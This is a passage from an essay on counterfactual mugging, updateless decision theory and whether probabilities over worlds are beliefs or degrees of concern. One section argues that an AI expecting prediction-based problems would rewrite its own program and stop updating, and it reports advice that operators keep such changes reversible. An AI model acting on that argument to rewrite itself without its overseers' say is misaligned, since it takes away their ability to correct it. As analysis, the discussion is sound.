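before the toss, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. UDT therefore pays. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, a wiki entry from the forum where Nesov and Dai were writing, gives refusal as the answer of both causal and evidential decision theory. Agents that follow these theories would have agreed to the deal beforehand, which makes them dynamically inconsistent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defines the consistency they lack in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*: a plan is rational to choose exactly when it is rational to carry out at every step.

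Omega doesn't need to be infallible. If he predicts correctly with probability *q*, someone who pays expects 5,000q − 50 and someone who refuses expects 5,000 × (1 − q), so paying is better whenever *q* is above 0.505. A company with a copy of an AI's program could probably predict the AI much more accurately than that.

### Three coins

Whether an updating agent pays depends on the kind of coin Omega tosses. If it is a quantum coin and the many-worlds interpretation is true, half of the agent's successors see heads. An agent that sees tails learns which branch it is in, but the other branch still exists, and the agent's policy determines whether Omega pays the people there. An updating agent that cares only about its own branch will refuse to pay, but an altruist will pay if it cares equally about both branches and counts the effect of its choice on Omega's prediction, because each $100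 given up in one branch brings $10,000 in the other.

The case is harder with an ordinary coin. Its path depends on the position of a thumb and the movement of the air, so from a given start it may land tails in nearly every quantum branch. Nesov specified such a coin and told readers not to care about the few branches where it landed differently, so that they couldn't justify paying by appealing to a half of reality where it landed heads. But if space is infinite, distant regions contain agents with the same memories whose coins started slightly differently and landed heads. An updating altruist's choice then depends on how large it thinks reality is. If it counts only its own share of the results, it loses $100 in a small world and gains a net $9,900 in a large one, so it pays if its credence in a large world is above 1%. An altruist that accepts SIA would already be practically certain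 of a large world.

Now suppose that Omega looks up the millionth binary digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. If it is 1, he asks for $100, and if it is 0, he pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid the $100. The digit is 1. Dai suggested that UDT should treat Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, where every mathematical structure exists, as its default picture of reality, but the digit is 1 there too, so nobody in any world receives the $10,000. An agent that updates on the digit therefore refuses to pay, however altruistic it is and however large the multiverse. An agent will pay only if it still uses its earlier credence of 0.5 that the digit is 0.

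| What Omega uses | Updates, cares about its own branch | Updates, cares about everyone | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum coin, many worlds true | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Ordinary coin | Refuses | Pays if its credence in a large enough world is above 1% | Pays |
| Digit of pi | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

A multiverse makes it easier to justify paying when the outcome depends on a coin, but not when it depends on the digit. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raised the question of where people who would pay get the 0.5 in their calculation. They can answer that it is the weight of a branch if the coin is quantum, but for the digit it measures only what the agent didn't know.

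The case for paying Omega in the digit problem is stronger if he asks for $100 whatever the digit is, and then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if the digit had come out the other way. An agent that pays in both cases ends up $9,900 richer for certain. An agent that treats its two possible responses as separate keeps its $100 and gets nothing more. However, an updating agent might also pay here, if it takes its own payment as good evidence that it would have paid in the other case. In Nesov's one-sided version, an agent that pays after seeing the digit gets nothing back.

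### Why an updating AI might rewrite itself

Someone who thinks paying is absurd may still have to expect advanced AIs to do it. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI chooses whatever has the highest expected utility by its current credences.
2. It expects that it may later face problems like counterfactual mugging, where others respond to what it would do in circumstances that never arise.
3. If it goes on updating, it will act in those problems in ways that its current credences rank below some other policy.
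4. It can rewrite its program, or build a successor, for less than the better policy is worth.

It follows that the AI will rewrite itself to carry out the policy that its present credences favour, and that it will stop updating.

The expected gain may be tiny. If the AI thinks it has a one in a million chance of meeting Omega, the rewrite is worth about half a cent. An AI whose code other parties can inspect would have more reason to expect such cases, but it would also have to consider that some of them may reward the opposite behaviour. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. With the original stakes, committing to pay is better only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 33%.

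Commitment can also be harmful in itself under some decision theories. Schwarz describes a two-stage game in which a predictor puts $100 in an opaque box for people who intend to take only that box. On his causal theory, a player can rationally form this intention only if they decide each stage separately, so a player who cannot bind their later choices does better than one who controls both stages at once.

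The argument also gives the AI no reason to ignore what it already knows. If it has learned the millionth digit of pi before it rewrites itself, it gives no weight to the other value, so it gains nothing by promising to pay. It will commit only over coins and digits it is still unsure about. UDT goes further by using a prior from before any observation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* nevertheless treats the argument as important for design, because self-modification is risky and dynamically inconsistent AIs have an incentive to attempt it. A builder could avoid some of that risk by making the AI consistent from the start.

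### The defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni (2024) accepts the self-modification argument but rejects UDT. His *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues for agents that update and then follow evidential decision theory. On his view, such an agent should commit to paying if it can do so before the coin lands. If it is "born into" the problem, with the coin already down and no commitment made, it should refuse to pay, because the world where the coin landed heads does not exist. He sees no inconsistency in this, because a rational agent takes the best action available to it, and a commitment changes which actions are available.

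DiGiovanni gives the same answer to the Dutch books against Sleeping Beauty. A thirder who follows evidential decision theory can see on Sunday that the two bets together lose money, so she will commit to taking only the first if she can. If she can't, she wakes up thinking tails is more likely than heads, and he sees no reason for her to refuse a bet that looks good given that belief.

He also objects that some people avoid these losses by giving up updating because it combines badly with evidential decision theory and altruism. Their beliefs about a coin then depend on their decision theory and on whom they care about, and someone unsure about decision theory would have to be unsure whether to update. This is a serious objection to adjusting credences until the bets come out right, but it doesn't affect UDT. As DiGiovanni notes, an agent that chooses policies by its prior doesn't use its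 later beliefs to decide, so it can form whatever beliefs it likes.

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argued that rational belief need not be proportioned to the evidence, because this requirement conflicts with compelling norms about how rational agents change over time. His argument gives some support to the idea that consistency with one's past can matter in its own right, but much more argument would be needed to show that an agent should pay Omega.

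DiGiovanni's most useful example shows that it isn't enough for an agent to stop updating. Ten people enter a room. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins $6 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who sees a red jacket, keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads and thinks only about their own money values the bet at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and accepts. But before anyone has seen a jacket, a policy of accepting is worth

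0.5 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.2

to each person. Someone who updates on the jacket lowers their credence in heads to 1/11 and declines. A UDT agent also declines, because it compares policies and so takes into account that it would probably have had no jacket after heads. An AI that stopped updating but went on choosing one act at a time would do worse than an ordinary Bayesian.

### Which prior, and when to fix it

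An AI that is going to stop updating has to settle which date's credences to keep using. DiGiovanni says it should use those it has when it rewrites itself. In the discussion of his post, Dai doubted that this was a natural stopping point. Suppose a person resolves today that, once they have solved the philosophical problems, they will become updateless with respect to today's credences. When the time comes, they could reflect that they would have made the same resolution at 15 if they had known about the idea, and ask why they shouldn't act as if they had, since only a historical accident prevented it. Another reader asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that power over them. DiGiovanni replied that the preferences of a hypothetical predecessor are not his own, so he has no mistake to correct.

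An AI has a more definite beginning than a person. A contributor to the discussion of Dai's 2009 post suggested that an AI should respond to each input with the output its creator would have listed in a giant table of the best outputs for every possible input. Such an AI pays Omega, because its creator, when writing the code, would have wanted it to. The prior would then be the creator's credences at that time.

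Cole Wyeth spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that they disagreed about how early a standpoint an agent should choose its policy from. The strongest view is "as early as possible", even before the agent existed, in case others studied its code when deciding whether to create it. But an agent that reasons from that point knows nothing about the universe, and any mistakes in its prior will influence its choices indefinitely. If it starts later, once it knows some basic facts, it could make its commitments then. Wyeth thought the obstacle was a lack of computing power, since a new agent can't think through every possible commitment at once. Under UDT, it instead works out later what it would have committed to.

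He instead preferred an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and makes each commitment using everything it knows at the time. He admitted that this could fail in a similar way, since the agent might begin rewriting itself as soon as it was switched on, when it knew almost nothing. He advised against letting a new agent modify itself unless its operators can undo the changes and restart it.

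### How much mathematics to ignore

An agent will pay Omega over a digit of pi only if it chooses as though it didn't know the digit. But it can't set aside all of its mathematics, because it needs arithmetic to work out that the policy is worth $4,950. Dai's 2009 theory leaves a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to decide which mathematics the agent may use, and he described the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

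The agent also has to work out what would happen if the digit of pi were different. This is harder than describing a world where a coin landed the other way, because a different digit contradicts the definition of pi, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The agent will get a sensible answer only if it stops reasoning before it reaches the contradiction.

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski (2024) imagined that Omega returns a week after the first payment, asks for money again and explains that he is using the same coin toss. By the agent's prior, the deal is as good as before, so a simple UDT agent pays again. If Omega comes every week for ten years, the agent pays $52,000 over a single toss that it has known about since the first visit. A commenter on Demski's post suggested that, in the version with a digit of pi, the agent might stop paying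 on the day it would have learned the digit without Omega. This seems more sensible than paying forever, but to apply the rule the agent has to know what it would have calculated if Omega had never come.

Wyeth's strongest objection was that an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. The danger is probably narrower. Suppose an AI fixes its prior when it is 99.9% confident in a conjecture, and later finds a disproof. It expects very few copies to find a disproof of something true, so in a bet that affects only copies that have found one, it can still bet against the conjecture, just as the measure-based reasoner bets on the printout. Its old error becomes harmful when it can make sacrifices for the sake of worlds it used to believe in. If Omega asks for $100 because the conjecture is false, the AI will pay as long as Omega would have given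 it more than about 10 cents if the conjecture had been true, even though it can prove that no world contains that reward.

Yet an agent can also lose by calculating too much. In a 2011 message on UDT2, Dai described two UDT agents in a prisoner's dilemma, one of which has far more computing time. While working out the consequences of its options, the faster agent is likely to simulate the slower one and discover its move. It then treats that move as fixed and defects, so the slower agent has no reason to cooperate. Dai suggested that both agents rewrite themselves, before a deadline, as a program that cooperates only if both have done so. The agents would have to choose how long to think as well as what to do. He later wrote that he wasn't very happy with this proposal.

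### Whether paying is irrational

Nesov's readers raised the stakes to test whether they would comply with Omega's request. In one version, Omega would have explained how to build a friendly AI if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, so he asks the agent to murder 15 people. In another, he would have filled ten Hubble volumes with everything humanity would ideally want, and now asks the agent to blow up this one. At even odds, a policy of agreeing has an expected value of 4.5 Hubble volumes, so an agent that follows UDT and values each volume equally destroys the one it lives in. If a digit of pi replaces the coin, the other ten volumes are logically impossible. One reader replied that anyone who seems to receive such an offer has more likely gone insane. That is a good reason for caution in practice, but it doesn't make the policy more attractive if the offer is real.

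Defenders of paying often point out that agents who pay do better on average. Schwarz rejected this standard in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's variant of UDT. In one of their examples, an agent can see $1,000 in one box and $1 million in another, which a predictor fills only for people who will leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz thought it was rational to take both boxes, because the agent is then certain to get $1,000 more. People who take one box usually end up richer, but he thought this was because the predictor rewards irrational people.

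In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) criticised starting with a verdict about a case and using it to justify a theory of choice. This criticism applies equally to people who accept UDT because it collects Omega's money and people who reject it because paying seems silly.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps UDT's recommendations but describes paying as cooperation with one's past self. This seems a fairer description of the dispute. The agent pays knowing it will get nothing in return, to keep a bargain it would have accepted earlier. People can reasonably disagree about whether such a bargain binds an agent that never made it. The bargain is harder to defend when it concerns a digit of pi, since the earlier self would have accepted only because it hadn't yet calculated the digit.

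Dai himself became less confident in UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that he wasn't sure it was "even on the right track", and suggested that its main achievement might have been to reveal problems few people had considered. One of these concerns indexical values, which involve words like "me" and "now". A selfish person about to see a quantum coin land cares about both of their future selves, and would promise to pay Omega. Afterwards, the self that sees tails cares only about its own money and wants to break the promise. Seeing the coin has changed what the person wants as well as what they know. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent's utility function ranks whole worlds without favoring the person making the choice. An AI built this way couldn't adopt a selfish human's values as they stand.

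## Whether measure is a fact about worlds or a degree of concern

An updateless agent gives each world a weight that no observation can change, so these weights may not be beliefs. They might instead describe how much of each world there is, or how much the agent cares about it. Dai raised this question on the everything-list almost eight years before he published his updateless theory.

### A bet on two universes

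Wei Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagined that only two universes are possible, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with a measure of 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment gives different results in A and B. Before the experiment, an agent can bet $10 at even odds on the result that occurs in A. Weighted by measure, the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $8.

The standard answer is to take the bet. Dai pointed out that this assumes the agent cares more about universes with more measure. An agent that cares only about B would refuse, and he thought it could do so rationally even if B had a measure of zero, because B would still have a kind of Platonic existence and the agent could care about what happens there.

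Finney replied that, in the theory that all universes exist, the probability of having an experience is proportional to the measure of the physical systems that produce it. Without this link, he argued, measure would be just a number attached to a universe and wouldn't explain anything. He compared Dai's agent to someone in a single universe who bets on an outcome with a 10% chance because it is the only outcome they care about. Such a bet is rational "in a certain sense", but the person usually loses.

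Dai thought the comparison failed. In a single universe, people like that would mostly lose, and evolution would eliminate them. In the multiverse, someone who cares only about B does very well in B, while someone who cares about A does badly there. Each succeeds in the universe that matters to them, so neither can cite their success as proof that they chose correctly.

Finney agreed that there was some symmetry, but said that each of us is more likely to encounter the high-measure universe, because that is what measure means. Suppose a programmer simulates two worlds with conscious inhabitants. Labelling one 0.9 and the other 0.1 wouldn't affect anybody's life, but running the first nine times as often might make people more likely to experience it. Dai answered that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and that it still wasn't clear why they should care nine times as much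 about that world.

They disagreed about whether there is a further fact, beyond everything that happens in A and B, about how likely an observer is to experience each. If there is, a person who cares about their own future has a reason to bet on A. Dai didn't think this would settle the matter for everyone, since people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see. An altruist could also have a reason to bet on A if measure is an amount of existence, because the bet would then benefit more people or more of each person. But this is a moral reason, and it depends on the premise that more existence matters more.

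Dai ended by proposing that all possible universes exist but that there is no objective measure over them. An agent's utility function would include a subjectively chosen measure of how much the agent cares about each universe. Given that measure, a theory of everything would determine how the agent should act. For example, an agent whose measure strongly favoured universes that are quick to compute should act as if it expected large-scale quantum computation to be impossible.

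### Certainty that everything exists

In April 2004 Dai took the idea further in an imagined dialogue with a Bayesian. The Bayesian agrees that many possible worlds fit their observations and that each corresponds to some mathematical structure. They give some probability to the hypothesis that all these structures exist. Dai claimed that the Bayesian could raise this probability to 1 and still act exactly as before, if they adopted a suitable measure of how much they care about each part of reality.

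Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.6 to the hypothesis that only world V exists, 0.3 to the hypothesis that only world W exists, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that both exist with equal measure. If value is proportional to measure, what happens in V has a weight of 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 in this person's decisions, and what happens in W has a weight of 0.35. Someone who is certain that both worlds exist, and who cares about them in the ratio 65 to 35, will make the same choices.

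Finney doubted that people are free to choose any measure they like, since some Bayesians accept philosophical arguments in favour of particular measures. He also asked how someone who chose a measure freely should respond to evidence. Bayesians have to follow a definite rule when they update on evidence, which seems inconsistent with choosing freely.

The urn example answers much of the question about evidence, because the updateless agent made the same predictions as a Bayesian without changing its weights.

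His doubt about freedom is harder to answer. Dai's argument shows that a suitable measure exists, but not that anyone is entitled to adopt it. If physics determines how much of V and W there is, a person who becomes certain that both exist can't also decide that the ratio is 65 to 35.

The argument also fails for people who don't value outcomes in proportion to their measure. Someone who mainly wants life to survive somewhere would rather lose half of all worlds for certain than take a 50% chance of losing all of them, so replacing uncertainty with measure would change their choices.

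### Four meanings for a weight

By 2009 Dai had held or considered four interpretations of probability. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* he found a problem with each.

| What exists | What a world's probability means | Dai's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | How strongly I believe that this world is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and very lucky that it contains life. We know nothing about the process that selects it, so we can't set the probabilities. |
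| All possible worlds | How strongly I believe that I am in this world | Before observing anything, I have no reason to favour one world over another, but the weights can't all be equal. |
| All possible worlds, some more real than others | How real this world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about the process that makes them so. |
| All possible worlds | How much I care about this world | The choice seems arbitrary, or else it adds another hard problem to the many we already have about values. |

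There may be infinitely many worlds. If there is one for every whole number, the weights can't all be equal and still add up to one, because equal positive weights add up to infinity and weights of zero add up to zero.

Dai objected that these interpretations are all arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but every prior seems to contain some information. He leaned towards treating probability as concern because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. This is a modest advantage, since nobody can answer the resulting moral question or the factual question it replaces. Most people also accept some limits on arbitrary concern. A person who cared less about the inhabitants of B simply because they live in B would seem prejudiced.

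Treating weights as degrees of concern also doesn't account for every probability that a measure-based reasoner needs. The 0.99 in the printout case could be a degree of concern, but the 0.5 can't be how the agent divides its concern between worlds, because the digit X is the same in all of them. The agent must either care about impossible worlds or keep ordinary degrees of belief for mathematics.

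### Exchanging probability for utility

An observer who sees only an agent's choices may be unable to tell belief from concern, for a simple mathematical reason. Let p be the probability of each world and u the utility of an action's result there. Choose any other set of probabilities q that gives each of these worlds more than zero, and define a new utility v = (p/q) × u. Then in every world

q × v = q × (p/q) × u = p × u

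so the sum of q × v over all worlds equals the sum of p × u. The factor p/q depends on the world and not on the action, so every action keeps its expected utility and the agent makes the same choices.

In Dai's bet, p is (0.9, 0.1) and u is (10, −10). If q is (0.5, 0.5), then v is (18, −2), and the two sums are

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × (−2) = 8

An agent would take the bet if it thought A was nine times as likely as B and valued a dollar equally in both, or if it thought they were equally likely and valued a dollar nine times as much in A.

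We can block the exchange by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every world. The second description violates this assumption because it values $10 at 18 in A and at 2 in B. If the assumption holds, p/q must be the same for both worlds, and since each set of probabilities adds up to 1, q must equal p. The statistician Leonard Savage used an assumption of this kind to show that an agent's preferences can determine a unique set of probabilities.

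Someone who thinks measure is a degree of concern can accept the rule as a convention for separating the two numbers. The weights are then unique, but they could still be either beliefs or degrees of concern. If the rule is instead a claim about what agents value, it assumes that they care equally about all worlds, which is the point in dispute.

In the 1960s Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a framework without Savage's assumption, in which agents rank events instead of bets. An event's desirability is how welcome the news of it would be, and an agent's own actions count as events with probabilities. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker derives probabilities and desirabilities from two main assumptions. The first, averaging, means that "E or F" ranks between E and F. The second, impartiality, means roughly that when an agent uses a third event to compare the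 probabilities of two equally welcome events, the result doesn't depend on which third event it uses.

The original and exchanged numbers rank every bet the same way, but they can rank news differently. An agent's ranking of news therefore rules out some exchanges that its ranking of bets allows. With the original numbers, the agent would rather learn that it will get $12 whichever world it is in than learn that it is in A and will get $10. With the exchanged numbers, the first piece of news is still worth 12 but the second is worth 18, so the agent would prefer the second.

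In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski describes other exchanges between probability and desirability that leave an agent's preferences unchanged, using an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. He draws each event as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose height is its probability times its desirability. The arrow's slope is then the event's desirability, and adding the arrows of two events that can't both happen gives the arrow for the event that either one happens. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes both quantities but preserves the agent's ranking of events, as long as no probability becomes negative.

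In his example, a traveller must choose a path and thinks two worlds are equally likely. In Left World, going left is worth 1 and going right −1. In Right World, going right is worth 0.5 and going left −0.5. Going left is better on average. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the traveller's probability of being in Left World is about 25% if they go left and 69% if they go right, as if the choice of path were evidence about the world. They still go left, because the desirabilities have changed to compensate. This rotation is possible only if no event has a desirability above about 1.73. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, no rotation is possible.

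One reader compared this to financial pricing. Suppose a recession has a 10% chance of happening, and investors pay 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does, because they would need the money more then. A trader can get that price from the 10% probability by valuing money more in a recession, or from a 20% "risk-neutral" probability by valuing money the same in either case. Another reader preferred to derive probabilities from consistency conditions on beliefs before introducing utilities, which keeps the two separate.

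The exchange between probability and concern works equally well in a single small universe. Someone who takes an umbrella might think rain is likely, or might think it unlikely but care a great deal about what happens if it rains. Few people conclude from this that the chance of rain is only a degree of concern. The mathematics shows that choices alone can't always separate belief from concern, but it doesn't settle whether there is a fact about measure.

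### Why not care only about worlds where one wins?

If weights are a matter of preference, an agent could apparently give more weight to the worlds it finds pleasant. A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why anyone should favour the simple, lawful worlds that science describes, since those worlds can kill us. There are infinitely many worlds where everything goes that reader's way, and others where people succeed in proportion to how much of their skin they cover in red paint.

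Dai replied that the right decisions still depend on an agent's preferences in a lawful way, and that people actually do care about worlds where things go badly and want to improve them. He thought people avoid switching to wishful weights for the same reason they avoid changing their utility functions to make everything infinitely good. He then asked whether conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real would persuade the reader to spend all their money on lottery tickets. If not, he argued, the reader already cared more about simple worlds. The reader called this a good point.

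We can check Dai's reply with the bet on A and B. Suppose an agent with weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B considers rewriting itself to care only about B. Its new self would bet the other way, losing $10 in A and gaining $10 in B. Using its present weights, the agent values this at −8, so it declines. Switching to more pleasant weights therefore doesn't help by the agent's current standards.

But this applies equally to every set of weights. An agent that starts out caring only about B also has no reason to change, and it will never observe evidence that it made a mistake. Someone who thinks measure is a fact can say that this agent is wrong about how much of reality B contains, while someone who thinks measure is a degree of concern can only say that they don't share its values.

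Another reader objected that caring about surviving until tomorrow doesn't normally mean giving death a probability of zero, since a person who did that would step in front of buses. This confuses the weight a person gives a world with the utility they assign to what happens there. A person who wants to live gives weight to the worlds where a bus hits them, and assigns a very low utility to that outcome. A weight of zero would mean they were indifferent to those worlds. In the 2001 discussion, George Levy noted that people who consider only the worlds where they survive could justify a plan to die unless they win the lottery. If they also care about their families, who go on living in the other worlds, they should buy life insurance instead.

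The original questioner also appealed to their experience of wishing for things when they were younger. It hadn't worked, and they took this as a sign that they would always find themselves in a world that follows simple laws. Dai suggested that this might be how it feels from the inside to be an algorithm that cares more about simple worlds. His suggestion fits their expectations about the future, but it doesn't explain why the wishes failed. On the concern view, other people with the same childhood found that their wishes came true, and the questioner simply isn't one of them.

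### What evidence can do

A reader raised the same issue with coins, which have landed heads about half the time in the past. The reader asked whether that regularity means anything if probability is only a degree of concern.

Observations can still affect decisions, depending on the initial weights. Suppose an agent sees a coin land heads ten times and has to bet on the eleventh toss. The possible worlds are the 2,048 sequences of eleven results. Two of these begin with ten heads, one continuing with heads and the other with tails. If the agent cares equally about all the sequences, it bets at even odds, just as it would have before the first toss. Now suppose that half of its concern goes to a world where the coin has heads on both sides, and the other half is spread evenly over the 2,048 sequences. After ten heads, worlds where the next toss is also heads have about 99.95% of the relevant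 weight, so the agent bets heavily on heads.

On the concern view, an agent learns and bets just as an ordinary Bayesian who used the same weights as credences would, but for a different reason. The Bayesian expects the next toss to be heads because the coin probably has two heads. The agent whose weights are degrees of concern bets on heads because it cares more about the world with the two-headed coin, though it knows that the world where tails comes next is just as real. This is another form of Finney's complaint about explanatory power, since an agent can use the concern view to decide what to do after ten heads, but the view doesn't make the ten heads any less surprising.

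### Caring about quantum branches

Philosophers of physics have examined the concern view in most detail for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) considered Alice, who is about to measure a particle's spin. One of her successors will see "up" and another "down". Simon Saunders had argued that Alice should feel uncertain about which of them she will become. Greaves replied that Alice already knows she will see "up" and knows she will see "down", so she has nothing left to be uncertain about.

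Alice still has to make decisions. Greaves proposed that she should care about each future branch in proportion to its squared amplitude, which physicists ordinarily use as a probability (the Born rule). If "up" has a weight of 0.9 and "down" 0.1, Alice will accept the same bets as if she thought "up" had a 90% chance. Greaves regarded any quantity that plays this role in rational action as a probability, whether or not anyone is uncertain.

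The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to prove that a rational agent must use these weights. Their argument relies mainly on symmetry. If two branches have equal weight, the agent should value the pair at the average of the two prizes. If the weights are instead 2/3 and 1/3, a suitable measurement can split the larger branch into two equal ones without changing its prize. Two of the three equal branches then have the first prize, so the agent should give that prize a weight of 2/3.

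The proof assumes that an agent doesn't care how someone carries out the measurement, as long as the state, the quantity measured and the prizes are the same. An agent that gave every branch equal weight would care, since some ways of measuring create more branches. Greaves thought the assumption was plausible for an agent that is uncertain about the result but much less so for one that knows every result will occur. She therefore preferred to accept the squared-amplitude rule as a basic principle of rational action, without proof.

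Greaves also used another Dutch book argument to try to show how experiments could support a theory in which everything happens. Before a measurement, an agent bets according to how much it cares about each branch. If it sees the result and then changes its credence in the theory by any rule other than Bayes's, someone can offer it a series of bets that loses money in every branch. She acknowledged that, worryingly, the argument doesn't affect an agent that ignores the result and leaves its credence unchanged, as a sceptic would recommend on the grounds that both results were certain to happen.

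The philosopher Huw Price disputed that rationality requires caring in this way. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), he argued that many worlds gives agents something new to have preferences about, namely the whole collection of branches. Maximising the weighted sum is one way of ranking such collections. A person who prefers a different ranking isn't irrational, because rationality governs how people pursue their preferences, not which ones they have.

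He gave an example in which a shark bites off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to copy his left leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that he will lose both legs. He accepts. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from that copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. This makes him much less happy about the operation, and learning that the other ward is in a quantum branch with very low weight doesn't help.

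Price thought that in a single world, we normally ignore unlikely victims because we are fairly confident that they won't exist. In the many-worlds case, we are certain that they will exist, so this reason no longer applies, and even a low-weight branch contains "real pain, despite its weight". Greaves had suggested that a person's successors in low-weight branches are fully real, but that there is less of each one. Price didn't see why the amount of a person's existence should affect how much others care about them.

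Price compared choices about branches to choices about groups of people, where many of us don't simply maximize the total benefit. Many parents would rather leave $1,000 to each of seven children than leave $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh, even though the unequal division makes nobody worse off. A person might also refuse to let any of their successors fall below some minimum. Greaves replied that the cases differ because all of a person's successors are that same person. Price answered that decision theory depends on what an agent cares about when it chooses. If he were dividing benefits among a group of children and learned that he would be reincarnated as one of them, rationality wouldn't require him to change his plan.

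Price's challenge to the weights seems sound, but his alternatives are hard to follow in practice. A doctor who gives a vaccine with a one in a million risk of death creates a branch where the vaccine kills the patient. Withholding it creates a branch where the disease kills the patient. A rule against letting any successor fall below a minimum forbids both choices. Counting branches equally doesn't help, because the number of branches isn't well defined. Price acknowledged that his suggestions fell well short of a complete policy. An agent that has to act in such a world needs some weights, even if nobody can prove which ones are right.

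The objection is also weaker when measure is a proportion of separate people. If one of 100 laboratories has a faulty printout, the pain of the person in that laboratory counts as much as anyone else's. The group with faulty printouts has a small weight only because it contains one person. The factual view is strongest for finite populations like this one. In an infinite space, the proportion again depends on how one counts.

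*Probability in Two Deterministic Universes* defends a similar view of quantum branches, on which the objective probability of an event is the proportion of worlds where it happens. It shows that in most worlds the observed frequencies will be close to the objective probabilities. As with Everett's result, this depends on which measure defines "most". Suppose Alice makes 100 measurements, each with a weight of 0.9 on "up". If we count every sequence of results equally, nearly all of them have about 50 "ups". If we weight them by squared amplitude, nearly all of the weight is on sequences with about 90. So we can't use the observed frequencies to decide which measure is correct without some prior reason to use it.

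The same paper generalises Deutsch and Wallace's proof to other theories with many worlds, and finds that a theory's dynamics determine the weights a rational agent should use. These weights are squared amplitudes in quantum mechanics, but involve no squaring in a classical theory called Kent's universe. If the proof's assumptions are acceptable, a rational agent isn't free to choose its weights on the branches of a given physical theory. This would limit the freedom that Dai proposed, though it wouldn't show how to compare universes with different laws.

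### What betting odds measure

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, found that the odds at which an agent would bet depend on the prize, so defining the agent's probability as those odds may not avoid the dispute.

Money, the obvious choice, can be worth different amounts in different circumstances. A person who thought hyperinflation had a 10% chance wouldn't be indifferent between $10 if it happens and $1 if it doesn't, because $10 would then buy very little. The value of a dollar could also depend on how many alien civilisations there are, if its owner wants to spend it on influencing the distant future.

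Matolcsi next tried experiences. The probability of an event is p if someone is indifferent between eating a piece of chocolate if the event occurs and eating one if a random number between 0 and 1 comes out below p. For Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails, this depends on the value of repeated chocolate. If eating a second piece after forgetting the first is as good as eating the first, her probability of heads is 1/3. If the repetition adds nothing, she cares only about having the experience at least once. A bet on heads gives her this with a probability of 1/2. With the random number, she has one chance after heads and two after tails, so she is indifferent when

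0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − (1 − p)²) = 0.5

which gives p of about 0.382. Matolcsi's own intuition was that the second piece adds something but less than the first, so his answer would lie between 0.333 and 0.382.

His cleanest prize was a new happy planet, so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. This prize deals with inflation and again gives 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem. But it fails for questions like "Am I in a simulation?", because the planet could appear inside the simulation or outside it. It may also fail for questions about the number of alien civilisations, since another happy planet might matter less in a universe that already has many.

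Matolcsi concludes that probability is a useful abstraction for everyday questions about rain or hyperinflation, where he assumes he lives in a material world outside any simulation. For questions about simulations, or about which observer one is, he asks what decision the answer will inform. He therefore doesn't side with either the self-sampling assumption (SSA) or the self-indication assumption (SIA), though he thinks SIA is usually closer to the truth.

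A commenter reasonably objected that this criticises certain definitions of probability and not probability itself. How likely something is and how one would bet on it seem to be different ideas, even if they often give the same number. Matolcsi's odds change with the prize because the prize's value varies between worlds, which is the exchange between probability and utility again. His examples show that bets measure a mixture of probability and utility, but the two could still be distinct.

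His method does clarify the printout case. Suppose a measure-based reasoner sees a 0 and must choose between getting a happy planet if X is 0 and getting one if a random number comes out below p. If each copy that makes the choice gets its own planet, the first option is worth 0.5 × 0.99m and the second is worth 0.5m × p, so the agent is indifferent when p is 0.99. If all the copies share one planet and one random number, the first option is worth 0.5 and the second is worth p, because some copies see a 0 whatever X is. The agent is then indifferent when p is 0.5. The same agent with the same evidence can therefore have either of Dai's two numbers as its betting odds, depending on how many planets are at stake.

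## Where the weights would come from

Dai stipulated that the computer fails in 1% of branches, so the measure-based reasoner chose its guess by comparing 0.99m people with 0.01m. An AI in a real multiverse would need a general rule for working out such weights, whether it regarded them as facts or as degrees of concern. It could count observers, square quantum amplitudes, draw a boundary around part of an infinite universe, or give more weight to observers that a short computer program can describe.

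### Counting copies

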